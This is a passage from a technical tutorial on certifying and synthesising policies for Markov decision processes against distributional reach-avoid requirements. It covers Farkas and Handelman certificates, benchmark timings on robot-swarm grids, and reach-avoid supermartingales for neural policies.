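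The proof applies Farkas' lemma assuming that some point satisfies the premises. The set I always contains the start, but when "outside T" is split into cases, some of them may be empty. For example, suppose the inequality μ(X) ≥ 0, which always holds, is added to the target in the narrow passage. "Outside T" then includes the case x < 0, which no distribution satisfies, so the implication for that case is trivially true. However, the multipliers treat x < 0 as x ≤ 0, which together with x ≥ 0 leaves the distributions with x = 0. One of these is (0, 0, 1), where nothing moves and R cannot decrease. The translation would therefore reject the correct certificate from the table.

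The full version of the lemma, which Chatterjee and colleagues state for PolyQEnt, closes this gap by allowing a second kind of proof, in which the multipliers show that the premises contradict each other. Here x and −x add up to 0, and since the premise −x > 0 is strict, this gives 0 > 0. By default, PolyQEnt leaves out these proofs because the smaller formulas are often easier to solve. Its positive answers remain correct, but it can miss certificates that exist.

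PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The bound holds because the final list of constraints is polynomial in the size of the MDP, the sets Init, T and H, and N_I, and because deciding whether real numbers exist that satisfy such constraints is in PSPACE. The running time can still grow exponentially. Akshay and colleagues (2023) remark that PSPACE is also the best known upper bound for using templates to find affine invariants of ordinary programs, and that it is unclear whether constraints of this form can be solved faster.

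### When the search fails

A search can end without a certificate in two ways. The solver may run out of time or stop without an answer, which gives no information about the policy. Or it may prove that the constraints have no solution, which rules out a certificate of that template size, provided that the translation covered empty premises and the exception for T. The user can then raise N_I and try again, but there is no general bound on N_I at which to stop.

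Some correct policies have no affine certificate of any size. Suppose everyone moves from L to M and then from M to U, where they stay. The requirement is that at least 90% are in M at some step, with at most 10% in U until then. If everyone starts in L, the requirement holds at step 1. Any invariant I must contain (1, 0, 0) and its successor (0, 1, 0), written in the order (L, M, U). If I is defined by affine inequalities, it also contains their midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 0). The midpoint is not in the target set T, so I must also contain its successor (0, 0.5, 0.5), which violates the 10% limit on U.

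The 2023 paper, which studies permanent safety, suggests computing the first few distributions explicitly and searching for an invariant only from there on. This helps here too, and in this example one step is enough because the second distribution is already in T.

Another remedy is a richer template. The polynomial inequality μ(L) · μ(M) ≤ 0, together with μ(U) ≤ 0, describes a set that contains only the two distributions of the stream up to the target, and R(μ) = μ(L) falls by 1 between them. For polynomial templates, a theorem of Putinar replaces Farkas' lemma. Its multipliers are polynomials instead of numbers, as *Template-based Program Synthesis using Stellensätze* (2022) describes, so the search has more unknowns. The translation is also complete only under extra conditions. One of them is that the conclusion is a strict inequality, but the conclusions of closure and decrease are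 non-strict.

The search fails at every template size for an incorrect policy, such as the narrow passage with p = 0.11, just as it does for the correct policy with L, M and U. Telling the two policies apart requires calculating the stream of distributions, which shows after one step that the policy with p = 0.11 is incorrect.

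## How is a policy synthesised together with its certificate?

If no policy is given, the solver must find the policy's action probabilities at the same time as R and I. For a memoryless policy, the 2024 method of Akshay and colleagues adds one unknown for each state and action. The unknowns for each state must be nonnegative and add up to 1. The templates for R and I do not change.

### Unknown action probabilities

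The narrow passage has a single new unknown, the probability p that an agent in A goes. One step takes the shares (a, x, g) to ((1 − p)a, pa, g + x). In the closure condition, the equation for the coefficient of a used to contain the known numbers 0.9 and 0.1. It now reads

(1 − p) · b_A + p · b_X = y · b_A + z_A + w,

so p multiplies the unknown coefficients of I. It multiplies those of R as well, because the fall of R in one step is

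p(r_A − r_X) · a + (r_X − r_G) · x.

This example is small enough to solve by hand for all values of p at once. Safety forces p ≤ 0.1, and reaching the target forces p > 0. For every such p, I = {μ(X) ≤ 0.1} and

R(μ) = (10 + 10/p) μ(A) + 10 μ(X)

form a certificate, because the fall of R works out to 10(a + x), which is more than 1 outside the target. R is again ten times the average remaining travel time, which from A is now 1/p + 1 steps. With p = 0.1 the starting value is 110, and with p = 0.0001 it is 100,010. Both are correct answers, and a solver that stops at the first solution may return either.

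Each product of unknowns pairs a coefficient of I or R with either an action probability or a Farkas multiplier, so the system stays quadratic and the PSPACE bound from policy verification still applies. If R and I were known, the system would be linear in the action probabilities and multipliers, and a linear program could search for a policy that R and I certify. For example, R = 210a + 10x with I = {x ≤ 0.1} is a valid certificate for exactly the policies with p between 0.05 and 0.1.

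Akshay and colleagues nevertheless solve for everything together, and in their 2023 paper on safety they call this the key to relative completeness. A procedure that fixed the policy first might pick one with no affine certificate. The joint search succeeds, at a large enough template size, whenever some memoryless policy has such a certificate. Leaving the policy open can even make the problem easier. In one test from the 2025 paper on omega-regular requirements, the share in one state had to stay between 0.332 and 0.334 until the share in another was 0.25. They report that certifying a given policy took about 4 seconds, while finding a policy with its certificate took less than 1 second. They attribute such cases to the solver finding a simple policy that was easier to verify.

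Synthesised policies can look odd. In the five-by-four grid of the 2024 paper, robots have a choice in seven cells, which adds 21 unknown probabilities to the 112 unknowns of the verification problem. Akshay and colleagues' solution sends robots down from the start cell with probability 5555/6144, and in another cell it sends them right with probability 1/8796093022208, or about one in nine trillion. An engineer would want to round that to zero. Rounding changes the policy, so the old certificate may no longer hold, but verifying the rounded policy is easier than synthesising one because its probabilities are known.

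If the solver proves that the constraints have no solution, this rules out only memoryless policies with a certificate of the chosen size, and other policies may still work. For example, with a target of 100% in G, the joint search fails at every template size, but the plan from the finite-horizon linear program reaches the target by step 11.

### How much must the policy know?

In 2023, Akshay and colleagues used their three-state MDP to give an example in which a policy must keep changing its action probabilities forever. Agents in A stay or move to B, agents in B move to C, and half of those in C return to A. The population starts with three quarters in A and one quarter in B, and B must hold exactly a quarter at every step.

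Every agent in B leaves at the next step, so a quarter of the population must move from A to B in every step. The fraction of agents in A that must move is therefore 1/(4μ(A)).

| Step | Share in A | Share in C | Probability of moving to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 5/16 | 7/16 | 4/5 |
| 4 | 9/32 | 15/32 | 8/9 |

The share in A at step i is 1/4 + 1/2^(i+1). It approaches 1/4 but never reaches it, so the probability approaches 1 and never takes the same value twice. Akshay and colleagues conclude that the policy needs both randomisation and infinite memory.

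The policy must randomise because all agents in A have the same history at step 0. A deterministic policy would make them all stay or all move, so B would hold either none or three quarters of all agents.

The claim about memory is true if all agents in A use the same probability at each step, but three memory values are enough if an agent's choice may also depend on its own past. At step 0, agents in A move with probability 1/3. After that, those that have never left A move with probability 1/2, and those that have come back from C move immediately. At step 2, for instance, a quarter of the population has never left A and an eighth has returned. Half of the first group and all of the second move, which is an eighth of the population each. By induction, a quarter of the population moves at every step.

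The same example proves that no fixed number of clock values suffices for every target. If the target is "exactly a quarter in B and at most 0.26 in A" and the agents share only a clock, the policy needs six different probabilities before the stream reaches the target. If 0.26 becomes 0.2501, it needs thirteen. The 2024 paper cites the example to argue that bounded memory is not enough for reach-avoidance. That cannot be literally right from one known start, because the stream reaches the target at some finite step N, and a clock that counts to N supplies all the memory the policy needs.

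### Why the current distribution is enough

A distributionally memoryless policy solves the example with a single formula, 1/(4μ(A)). Akshay and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that if any policy, with any amount of memory, satisfies a reach-avoid requirement, then a distributionally memoryless one does too.

For a single start μ0, the proof begins with a policy that meets the requirement and reaches T in the fewest steps, N. It then removes the agents' individual memories. For each step t and state s, it computes the fraction of agents there that take each action, and every agent in s uses those fractions as its action probabilities. The flows between states stay the same, so the stream does too. For the three-value memory above, this gives (1/8 + 1/8) / (3/8) = 2/3 at step 2, as in the table.

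The probabilities could still depend on the time step, but this matters only if the same distribution occurs at two steps i < j with different instructions. In that case, the agents could do from step i onward what they would have done from step j onward, skipping the steps in between. The shortened stream visits only distributions from the old one, so it is still safe, and it reaches T in N − (j − i) steps, which contradicts the choice of the fastest policy. So μ0, …, μN are all different, and the policy can assign one instruction to each distribution.

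In the universal version, streams from different starts may pass through the same distribution μ and continue differently, because the original policy depends on their history. For each μ, the proof therefore uses the continuation with the fewest steps left to T. Every step lowers that number by at least one, so every stream reaches T. For permanent safety, which has no target, the 2023 proof instead has the policy repeat the same safe loop forever once a distribution recurs.

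The theorem guarantees that such a policy exists but does not bound how complicated its dependence on μ may be. The constructed policy lists instructions for the distributions on one stream, and its choices everywhere else are arbitrary.

### A template for policies that react

To search for such a policy, a solver needs a formula with finitely many unknown coefficients. Both the 2023 and the 2024 paper use a quotient of two affine expressions,

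π(act | s) = num_{s,act}(μ) / den_s(μ).

Each numerator has its own coefficients, and all actions in one state share a denominator. For every μ in I, each numerator must be nonnegative, the numerators in a state must add up to the denominator, and the denominator must be at least 1. The last condition prevents division by zero. Any other positive bound would also work, since the numerators and denominator can be scaled together.

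A quotient suits these problems because the share that moves is μ(s) times a probability, so μ(s) cancels if the probability has a multiple of it in the denominator. In the 2023 example, the share that moves is μ(A) · 1/(4μ(A)) = 1/4, whatever μ(A) is. The program of Akshay and colleagues found this policy together with the invariant {μ(A) ≥ 1/4, μ(B) = 1/4} in 3 seconds, but only after they had given the solver the correct values of eight of its 92 variables.

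The fastest policy for the narrow passage doesn't fit the template. It uses 0.1/μ(A), which exceeds 1 when μ(A) falls below 0.1, and then switches to a different rule. A smooth relative does fit:

p(μ) = 1 / (1 + 10 μ(A)).

The policy chooses "go" with probability 1/(1 + 10 μ(A)) and "stay" otherwise, so agents are more likely to go as A empties.

| Step | Share in A | Probability of "go" | Share in X | Share in G |
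|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.091 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.819 | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| 6 | 0.471 | 0.175 | 0.085 | 0.445 |
| 12 | 0.051 | 0.663 | 0.050 | 0.899 |
| 13 | 0.017 | 0.854 | 0.034 | 0.949 |

The population reaches the target at step 13, compared with step 23 under the constant probability 0.1 and step 10 under the fastest policy. The set I = {μ(X) ≤ 0.1} and the function R(μ) = 120 μ(A) + 10 μ(X) together form a certificate.

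### From Farkas' lemma to Handelman's theorem

Checking this certificate runs into a difficulty that memoryless policies don't cause. The share that enters the passage is a/(1 + 10a), so the conditions are no longer affine in the distribution. Since the denominator is positive, one can multiply both sides of each inequality by it. The closure condition 0.1 − a/(1 + 10a) ≥ 0 becomes

0.1(1 + 10a) − a = 0.1 ≥ 0,

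which is plainly true. The decrease condition requires 110a/(1 + 10a) + 10x − 1 ≥ 0 outside the target, and multiplying it out gives

100a + 10x + 100ax − 1 ≥ 0.

The term 100ax is a product of two shares. Farkas' lemma proves inequalities by adding up multiples of affine premises, and no such sum contains a product. The way out is to allow products of premises. If a ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0, then ax ≥ 0 too, so a product of premises is another true premise. Outside the target a + x − 0.1 is positive, and the left side equals

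10 · (a + x − 0.1) + 90 · a + 100 · a · x.

Every term is nonnegative, so the condition holds. The same calculation shows that 120 is larger than necessary. With R = 30a + 10x, the expression is 10 · (a + x − 0.1) + 100 · a · x, so the certificate guarantees arrival within 30 steps. For the constant probability 0.1, the best affine R with this invariant gave 110.

Handelman's theorem (1988) gives conditions under which proofs of this kind exist. If the solutions of finitely many affine inequalities f1 ≥ 0, …, fk ≥ 0 form a nonempty, closed and bounded set, then every polynomial that is strictly positive on that set is a sum of products of the f's with nonnegative coefficients. A product may have any number of factors and may repeat them. The distributions in I form a bounded set, so the theorem fits the problem.

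The solver now looks for one multiplier per product. The theorem doesn't limit the number of factors, so the user must choose a maximum, K. The algorithm writes one equation for each combination of shares, such as a, x, ax or a², and passes the equations to the solver as before.

The number of multipliers grows quickly with K. In the five-by-four grid, each implication has 19 premises and needs 20 multipliers under Farkas' lemma, or 210 with K = 2. K = 2 is enough only if the conditions have degree 2, as they do when a single state has a choice or when all states share a denominator. If each of the seven cells that offer a choice has its own denominator, clearing the denominators produces polynomials of degree 8. Unless the highest terms cancel, K must then be at least 8, which requires at least 2,220,075 products per implication. Nobody has published a run of that kind. In the 2023 experiments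 only the three-state example used the quotient template, and the 2024 experiments were limited to memoryless policies.

### Why the guarantee is weaker

With quotient policies, the method remains sound, because a sum of nonnegative products is nonnegative however the solver found it, but it is no longer relatively complete. Akshay and colleagues correctly state this loss of completeness in the main text of the 2024 paper, although a passage in its appendix calls the extended algorithms relatively complete.

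Part of the loss comes from the bound K. For example, the polynomial (a − 1/2)² + 0.01 is strictly positive on the interval from 0 to 1, so Handelman's theorem guarantees a proof from the premises a ≥ 0 and 1 − a ≥ 0. The shortest such proof uses products of 25 factors, so a search with K = 10 would not find it.

Inequalities that hold with equality at some point are harder to prove. For example, (a − 1/2)² ≥ 0 is true but has no proof of this form for any K, because every product of a and 1 − a is positive at a = 1/2, where the left side is zero. The theorem covers only strict inequalities, while closure, nonnegativity and decrease are non-strict. This hardly matters for R, since one can scale it up and add a constant to create some slack. An invariant, however, may have no slack. If B must hold exactly a quarter, for instance, every step lands on the boundary of I.

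Non-strict inequalities often still have proofs. In the 2023 example, the condition that μ(A) stays at or above 1/4 becomes, after multiplying out, 2 · μ(A) · (μ(A) − 1/4) ≥ 0, a single product of two premises. The 2023 algorithm accepts such proofs, but the 2024 version also requires a positive constant in every sum. Read literally, the 2024 version can never succeed, because the requirement that the numerators add up to the denominator is an equation, and zero cannot equal a positive constant plus nonnegative terms. An implementer should allow the constant to be zero, which is still sound.

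The template also excludes some policies, such as the fastest one for the narrow passage, which changes its rule at μ(A) = 0.1. The 2023 paper suggests using quotients of polynomials, which can approximate more shapes but make the systems even larger.

Given these drawbacks, it makes sense to try a memoryless policy first. Memoryless policies were enough for every synthesis task in the 2025 experiments by Akshay and colleagues, which included robot swarms on grids of up to five by five cells.

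### Running a policy that depends on the distribution

An agent that follows p(μ) = 1/(1 + 10 μ(A)) must know what share of the population is still in A. In general, an agent may need the share in every state, since every coefficient in the template can be nonzero. A designer can set some coefficients to zero in advance so that agents in each state use only shares they can measure. The solver then has fewer unknowns and fewer policies to choose from.

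If the start is known exactly, the agents don't have to measure anything. The stream is deterministic, so the operator can calculate it beforehand and give the agents a timetable: go with probability 0.091 at step 0, 0.099 at step 1, 0.109 at step 2 and so on. Akshay and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that, from a fixed start, a distribution-based policy amounts to a time-dependent one.

The timetable doesn't adapt when the start differs from the plan. If half of the agents are already in G and the rest follow the timetable for a full A, 90% of the population is in G at step 11. Agents that know μ(A) begin with probability 1/6 and reach 90% at step 7. Under a universal requirement, the agents therefore have to observe the distribution to benefit from the policy, because each start produces a different stream.

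Suppose the agents estimate the share in A as â when it is really a. The share that enters the passage is then a/(1 + 10â), which is at most 0.1 as long as â is no more than 0.1 below a. An estimate that is too high only slows the population down. Since â never exceeds 1, at least one agent in eleven leaves A at every step, and a population that starts entirely in A reaches the target by step 26 at the latest. The fastest policy has no such margin because it uses 0.1/â, so any underestimate while A is still well filled pushes the passage over its cap.

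### Time-dependent policies for a single run

Memoryless policies without randomisation are enough when only the single-run probability matters. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, November 2026) proved that when the problem also limits the probability of failure, time-dependent policies can beat every memoryless one by a margin arbitrarily close to 1.

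In one example, a robot can wait or try to reach a goal. Each try leaves it where it is with probability 0.9. Otherwise it either reaches the goal or crashes, and for one choice of the example's parameter it reaches the goal in 99% of these cases. The probability of ever crashing must be at most 0.0099.

A memoryless policy that tries with any positive probability will eventually succeed or crash, and it crashes with probability 0.01. This is above the limit, so the only permitted memoryless policy never tries, and it succeeds with probability 0. The robot can do better by choosing at random once, at the start. With probability 0.99 it keeps trying until it succeeds or crashes, and otherwise it waits forever. It then crashes with probability 0.99 · 0.01 = 0.0099 and succeeds with probability 0.9801.

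The coin toss is equivalent to a time-dependent policy in which the robot's probability of trying starts at 0.99 and falls to about one half by step 44. The probability falls because the longer the robot has gone without a result, the more likely it is to have drawn "wait". If u is the probability that the robot is still at the start, it tries with probability 1 − 0.01/u. This is a quotient of affine expressions, so the distributional template contains the policy.

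It also has a simple invariant. Let c be the probability of having crashed, and let I be the conditions u ≥ 0.01 and c ≤ 0.01(1 − u). One step lowers u by 0.1(u − 0.01) and raises c by a hundredth of that amount, so both inequalities still hold. Together they imply c ≤ 0.0099 at every step.

A distributional reach-avoid requirement with the same numbers would be easier to meet. Suppose that at least 98% of a swarm must reach the goal, with at most 0.99% crashed until then. If every robot tries at every step, the swarm reaches the target at step 44, and the crashed share is below the limit at every earlier step. At step 44 the share is just above the limit, at about 0.9903%, but the limit only has to hold until the target is reached. The memoryless policy fails under the limit of Omidi and colleagues because that limit applies permanently.

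Computing the best policy is also much easier in their setting. Goal and crash are permanent, so only the probabilities of eventually reaching them matter, and a single linear program finds these. Omidi and colleagues use its solution to build two memoryless policies and a rule for switching once, at random, from one to the other. In a six-state example with a required safety of 0.85, the combination reaches the goal with probability 0.537. One of the two policies alone meets the safety requirement but reaches the goal with probability only 0.383, while the other reaches it with probability 0.591 but does not meet the requirement. The robot needs one bit of memory to record whether it has switched. This method does not work for a cap on the passage at every step, because the cap constrains when agents cross as well as where they end up.

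## How large a system can be certified, and what sets the limit?

The largest system certified against a distributional reach-avoid requirement in published experiments has 88 states, and its policy was given as input. When the solver also had to find the policy, the largest system certified had 15 states. Certificates for single-run probabilities usually take less than a minute for MDPs with up to 100,000 states. The bottleneck is finding the certificate, since checking one requires solving only a few small linear programs.

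### Reach-avoid experiments on grids

Akshay and colleagues tested their 2024 method mainly on robot swarms in grids. In every grid, at least 90% of the robots must reach the goal cells, and until then at most 10% may be in the limited cells. The largest grid also has four forbidden cells, which no robot may enter. Every task has one known initial distribution, which in three of the grids splits the swarm evenly between two start cells.

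Two other models are five-state Markov chains. One describes insulin in the body, and the other describes a reader following links between web pages, as in PageRank. Neither has actions to choose from, so verification and synthesis are the same task.

The Python prototype builds the constraints with SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, and passes them to the SMT solver Yices. The solvers Z3 and MathSAT seemed consistently slower. All models used template size 1, and the experiments ran on a consumer PC with 16 GB of memory and a ten-minute time limit.

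In the table, each time is the preparation time plus the solver time, in seconds.

| Model | States | State-action pairs | Unknowns, verification | Time | Unknowns, synthesis | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×4 grid | 7 | 19 | 64 | 1 + <1 | 82 | 2 + <1 |
| Grid with two starts | 7 | 18 | 64 | 1 + <1 | 81 | 2 + <1 |
| 3×5 grid | 11 | 30 | 88 | 3 + <1 | 115 | 7 + <1 |
| Slippery grid | 12 | 37 | 94 | 3 + <1 | 130 | 12 + 11 |
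| 5×4 grid | 15 | 29 | 112 | 2 + <1 | 133 | 6 + 1 |
| 8×8 grid | 32 | 99 | 216 | 8 + 1 | 312 | 19 + timeout |
| 20×10 grid | 88 | 280 | 642 | 68 + 2 | 921 | 238 + timeout |
| Insulin | 5 | – | 74 | 2 + 3 | – | – |
| PageRank | 5 | – | 52 | 2 + <1 | – | – |

Akshay and colleagues report seven of these models in the main paper. Verification succeeded on all seven, and synthesis succeeded on three of five. The grid with two starts and the slippery grid are in the appendix, and both tasks succeeded on each.

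The two synthesis timeouts occurred on grids where a solution exists. On each grid, verification found a certificate of template size 1 for a memoryless policy. That policy and its certificate satisfy the synthesis constraints, so a solver with unlimited time would eventually find a solution.

### Experiments with other requirements

Akshay and colleagues' 2023 method, which proves that the stream of distributions stays in the safe set forever, solved five small models in 2 to 10 seconds each, with template sizes of 2 or 3. The largest is a chain of ten states, s1 to s10. The population starts evenly spread, and at each step everyone moves to the next state, except that half of those in s10 go back to s9 and the rest stay. At least a tenth of the population must always be in s10.

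The program found the invariant μ(s9) + μ(s10) ≥ 1/5 and μ(s10) ≥ 1/10. The first inequality still holds after a step because no probability leaves s9 and s10. The second still holds because the next value of μ(s10) is μ(s9) + μ(s10)/2, which is at least half of μ(s9) + μ(s10) and so at least 1/10.

The 2025 experiments by Akshay and colleagues cover omega-regular requirements, again with template size 1. In the grid tasks, 90% of the robots must be in a target cell infinitely often. Two of the five grid tasks also allow at most 50% of the robots in a narrow passage at any time. The other tasks include conditional statements about PageRank, such as "whenever one page has at least 20% of the readers, another page eventually does too".

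| Model | Task | Unknowns | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 grid | Synthesis | 171 | under 2 s |
| 3×3 grid with cap | Synthesis | 277 | under 5 s |
| 4×4 grid | Synthesis | 286 | under 10 s |
| 4×4 grid with cap | Synthesis | 448 | 12 s |
| 5×5 grid | Synthesis | 435 | 302 s |
| PageRank, seven requirements | Verification | 253–630 | 5–136 s |
| Drug model, two requirements | Verification | 176 and 365 | under 1 s and 102 s |
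| Three-state MDP from 2023, six tasks | Both | 85–233 | up to 7 s |

The program solved all 20 tasks. Akshay and colleagues describe its times as comparable to or lower than those of earlier methods on benchmarks of similar size. The 5×5 grid is an exception. It took 302 seconds, while the 2024 program needed about 7 seconds in total for the 5×4 grid. The requirements differ, though, and a recurring requirement needs a separate set of coefficients for each automaton state. The shortest times are approximate, since two rows of the published table list more solver time than total time.

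### Products of unknowns

The solver took 2 seconds on the verification problem for the 20×10 grid, which has 642 unknowns, but ran out of time on the synthesis problem for the 8×8 grid, which has only 312. Akshay and colleagues attribute this to the simpler structure of the verification problem. The difference is clearer when we count the products of unknowns.

Verification has 6n + 22 unknowns for n states and one inequality in each of I, T and H. Of these, 2n + 2 are the coefficients of R and I, and the rest are Farkas multipliers. This formula gives the 64, 88, 94 and 112 unknowns of the smaller grids.

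Verification would be a linear program if the four multipliers that apply to the invariant were fixed. Their number does not depend on the grid's size. In the 5×4 grid, they appear in 64 products of unknowns.

In synthesis, the action probabilities are also unknown, and they are multiplied by the coefficients of R and I. In the 5×4 grid, the cells with a choice of action have 28 combinations of an action and a next cell, and each combination gives one product with a coefficient of I and one with a coefficient of R. To make the problem linear, we would now have to know either the four multipliers and the 21 action probabilities or the 32 coefficients of R and I. The 8×8 grid has about 100 numbers in the first option and 66 in the second. The 20×10 grid has more than 280 in the first and 178 in the second.

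This count comes from the form of the constraints, and a general-purpose solver may not exploit that form. But the count fits the timings, because verification always has the same few hard unknowns, while in synthesis their number grows with the grid.

### Unpredictable solver times

A solver's running time also varies randomly between runs. Akshay and colleagues report that the same instance sometimes took 10 or 100 times as long, which they attribute to the solver's random initialisation. In 2023, restarting a computation could change its duration from seconds to hours.

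The number of unknowns is a poor guide to solver time. In synthesis, the slippery grid has 130 unknowns and took the solver 11 seconds in the fastest of three runs, while the 5×4 grid has 133 unknowns and took 1 second. In the 2025 experiments, a PageRank requirement with 569 unknowns took 136 seconds and one with 630 took 6 seconds.

Small changes in the formulation also affect running time. Since the safe set H contains the invariant I, the conditions "if μ is in I, then …" and "if μ is in I and in H, then …" are equivalent, but Akshay and colleagues found that using the longer one was drastically faster.

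With variation this large, a single ten-minute timeout is weak evidence that a problem is hard, because a hundredfold slowdown would turn a six-second task into a ten-minute one.

One remedy is to run several solvers in parallel. In 2023, Z3 was quicker at recognising that constraints had no solution, while MathSAT was usually better at finding solutions. Chatterjee and colleagues, who tested PolyQEnt, also recommend running several solvers. When they set an option in PolyQEnt to leave out proofs that work by showing the premises contradictory, MathSAT proved that 148 C programs terminate, up from 44, while Z3's total hardly changed, from 154 to 153.

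A second remedy, setting most multipliers to zero at first, has given mixed results. Akshay and colleagues suggested it after noticing that most multipliers turn out to be zero. In tests of PolyQEnt's version with a 180-second limit, at least one of the two solvers proved termination for 113 C programs, down from 154 without it. PolyQEnt solved 30 of 32 program-synthesis tasks with or without it. None of these tests involved MDPs, so the effect on distributional certificates could differ.

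The 2025 experiments used PolyQEnt with both solvers, but only on grids with up to 25 cells, so they don't show whether PolyQEnt could solve the two synthesis tasks that timed out in 2024.

### Slow preparation and the template size

In the larger verification tasks, building the constraints took longer than solving them. For the 20×10 grid, building them took 68 seconds in verification and 238 seconds in synthesis. From the 8×8 to the 20×10 grid, the number of unknowns in verification roughly tripled and the time to build the constraints rose about eightfold. Akshay and colleagues blame their naive use of SymPy, since in theory this step takes polynomial time and needs no complicated data structures. Faster code for handling affine expressions would help. The 2025 program built its constraints in at most a few seconds, but its grids were so small that the 2024 program would also have needed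 only seconds.

The template size is a more fundamental problem because the user has to guess it. Template size 1 was enough for every benchmark in 2024 and 2025, but the muddy passage shows that an example can easily need a second inequality.

For the 5×4 grid, raising the template size from one inequality to two would increase the unknowns in verification from 112 to 154 and the products from 64 to 160. The multipliers that prevent the problem from being a linear program would increase from 4 to 10. In general, there are N_I(N_I + 3) of these multipliers for template size N_I, as long as T and H have one inequality each. In 2025, Akshay and colleagues reran 12 of their benchmarks with template size 2, and their tool solved only 8 within five minutes. All 12 have a solution at size 1 and therefore also at size 2, so the larger template only made solutions harder to find.

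### What does not grow

None of these figures depends on the number of robots. Akshay and colleagues emphasise this advantage over classical model checkers, but any method that works with distributions has it, with or without certificates, including forward iteration and the linear program for a fixed deadline.

### What the benchmarks measure

Each 2024 benchmark has a single known initial distribution, and in verification the policy is known too, so forward iteration can check the requirement directly. On the 20×10 grid, each step needs at most 292 multiplications, one for each possible transition, so a thousand steps need fewer than 300,000.

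For synthesis, the linear program is the natural comparison. With 280 state-action pairs and 50 steps, it has 14,000 variables and 4,400 flow equations. If the swarm needs 200 steps to get through the limited cells, the program has 56,000 variables, which is still an ordinary size.

Fu and Dubey ran a comparison of this kind for a similar task on a 36-cell grid. A wall in the grid has three openings, each of which may hold at most 30% of the agents. With five actions and 20 steps, the linear program has 3,600 variables. They solved it exactly for each possible arrival time but don't report its running time separately. Their own method, which is much more demanding, took 53 to 174 seconds per fleet size on a laptop, including 500 simulated runs of each method's policy.

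The two timeouts in 2024 show how hard it is to find a memoryless policy together with an affine proof, not that it is hard to steer a swarm through an 8×8 grid. The benchmarks don't test whether the advantages of such a policy, which needs no clock, justify the extra effort.

Akshay and colleagues say they had no reasonable baseline because they knew of no existing automated method for distributional reach-avoidance. They wanted to show that certificates can be found for systems of reasonable size without heuristics or optimisation. This is fair if a baseline has to produce a certificate that covers all future steps or many initial distributions. It is less convincing for these tasks, where forward iteration already gives a proof.

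The 2023 and 2025 requirements are a better test because they concern infinitely many steps, so no finite list of distributions proves them by itself. Sometimes, though, a finite calculation and a short argument are enough. In the ten-state chain, the whole population is in the last two states after eight steps. From then on, the share in s10 at the next step is 1 − μ(s10)/2, which is at least one half. Together with a calculation of the first eight steps, this bound proves the requirement.

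The linear program could also help find memoryless policies. One could average its plan over time to get a candidate policy and then verify it, which is easier than searching for a policy directly. The candidate can fail, however, as it does in the narrow passage example. In the ten-step plan, the shares in A at steps 0 to 9 add up to 5.5, and 0.9 of the population enters the passage, so the average probability of entering is 0.9/5.5, or about 0.16. With this probability, 16% of the agents enter at the first step, which breaks the 10% cap. Halving the probability gives a policy that works.

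*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026) illustrates the same trade-off for requirements that compare the probabilities with which runs reach certain states. Its tool considers all policies, including those with memory and randomisation. In a security case study, it solved an instance with 1,425,379 states in 556 seconds and timed out at 6.5 million. The smaller class of memoryless policies that never randomise was harder to search. Of two other tools that search only this class, one needed 51 minutes for 423 states, and the other solved an instance with 13,039 states in 21 seconds but timed out at 307,175.

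The 2024 grid tasks also leave out long arrival times and many possible starts, the cases that favour certificates. None of them requires a universal certificate or uses a policy chosen to reach the target slowly.

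## How is a learned neural-network policy certified?

If the MDP has finitely many states, a learned policy needs almost no special treatment. An engineer can run a neural network that maps the current state to action probabilities once in each state and record the results in a table. This table is a memoryless policy with known probabilities, which the verification method of Akshay and colleagues takes as input.

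The certificate then covers the table, not the network. Network outputs are floating-point numbers that may add up to 0.9999999, while the solver works with exact fractions, so the engineer must round each row to sum to exactly 1. In the narrow passage, a network that has learned to be as fast as possible might output 0.1000003 for "go", which breaks the 10% cap at the first step. Rounding this down to 0.0999 gives a policy the method can certify, but the robots must then use the table instead of the network.

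A network that also takes the current distribution as input can't be written as a table, because there are infinitely many distributions. If it uses only ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output 0 otherwise, and its outputs serve directly as probabilities, then it is affine on each of finitely many regions. Every certificate condition then splits into one case per region, and 20 such units can produce up to about a million regions.

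### Policies on continuous states

Learned policies often control machines such as pendulums, cars or aircraft, whose state is a list of real numbers. A finite list of shares can't represent a distribution over such states, so the templates for R and I would need infinitely many coefficients. No published method appears to certify a neural policy on such a system directly against a distributional reach-avoid requirement.

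The closest work is *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (2025), which tracks sets of state distributions through non-linear dynamics. Its benchmarks include dynamics given by neural networks with several hidden layers. The method bounds its error in Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another.

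Such a bound also limits the error in a share. If the calculated and true distributions are at most w apart, then at most a fraction w/d of the mass has to move farther than d to turn one into the other. The true share in the goal is therefore at least the calculated share lying more than d inside the goal, minus w/d. With w = 0.001 and d = 0.05, the subtracted term is 2 percentage points. Checking the shares at every step until the target is reached would prove the unit version of a requirement, as forward calculation does for a finite MDP.

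### Reach-avoid supermartingales

The established methods for neural policies certify the single-run probability. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, consider systems in which the next state is f(x, π(x), ω), where x is the current state, π(x) the policy's action and ω a random disturbance. Their certificate is a continuous function V on states, which they call a reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove that a run reaches the target before any unsafe state with probability at least p, where p is below 1, V must meet four conditions:

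1. V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 in every initial state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. There is an ε > 0 such that the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε, for every x outside the target with V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

The proof stops each run when it enters the target or reaches a state where V is at least 1/(1 − p). Until then, the expected value of V falls by at least ε per step. Because it cannot become negative, the run almost surely stops, after at most 1/ε steps on average.

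The average value of V at the stopping point is at most its starting value, which is at most 1. If a run stops at a value of 1/(1 − p) or more with probability q, this average is at least q/(1 − p), so q is at most 1 − p. All other runs stop in the target, and they do so without visiting an unsafe state, because V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.

In the icy passage, where 5% of the agents that try to cross fall into the ditch D, a policy that goes with probability 0.1 has the following certificate for p = 0.94:

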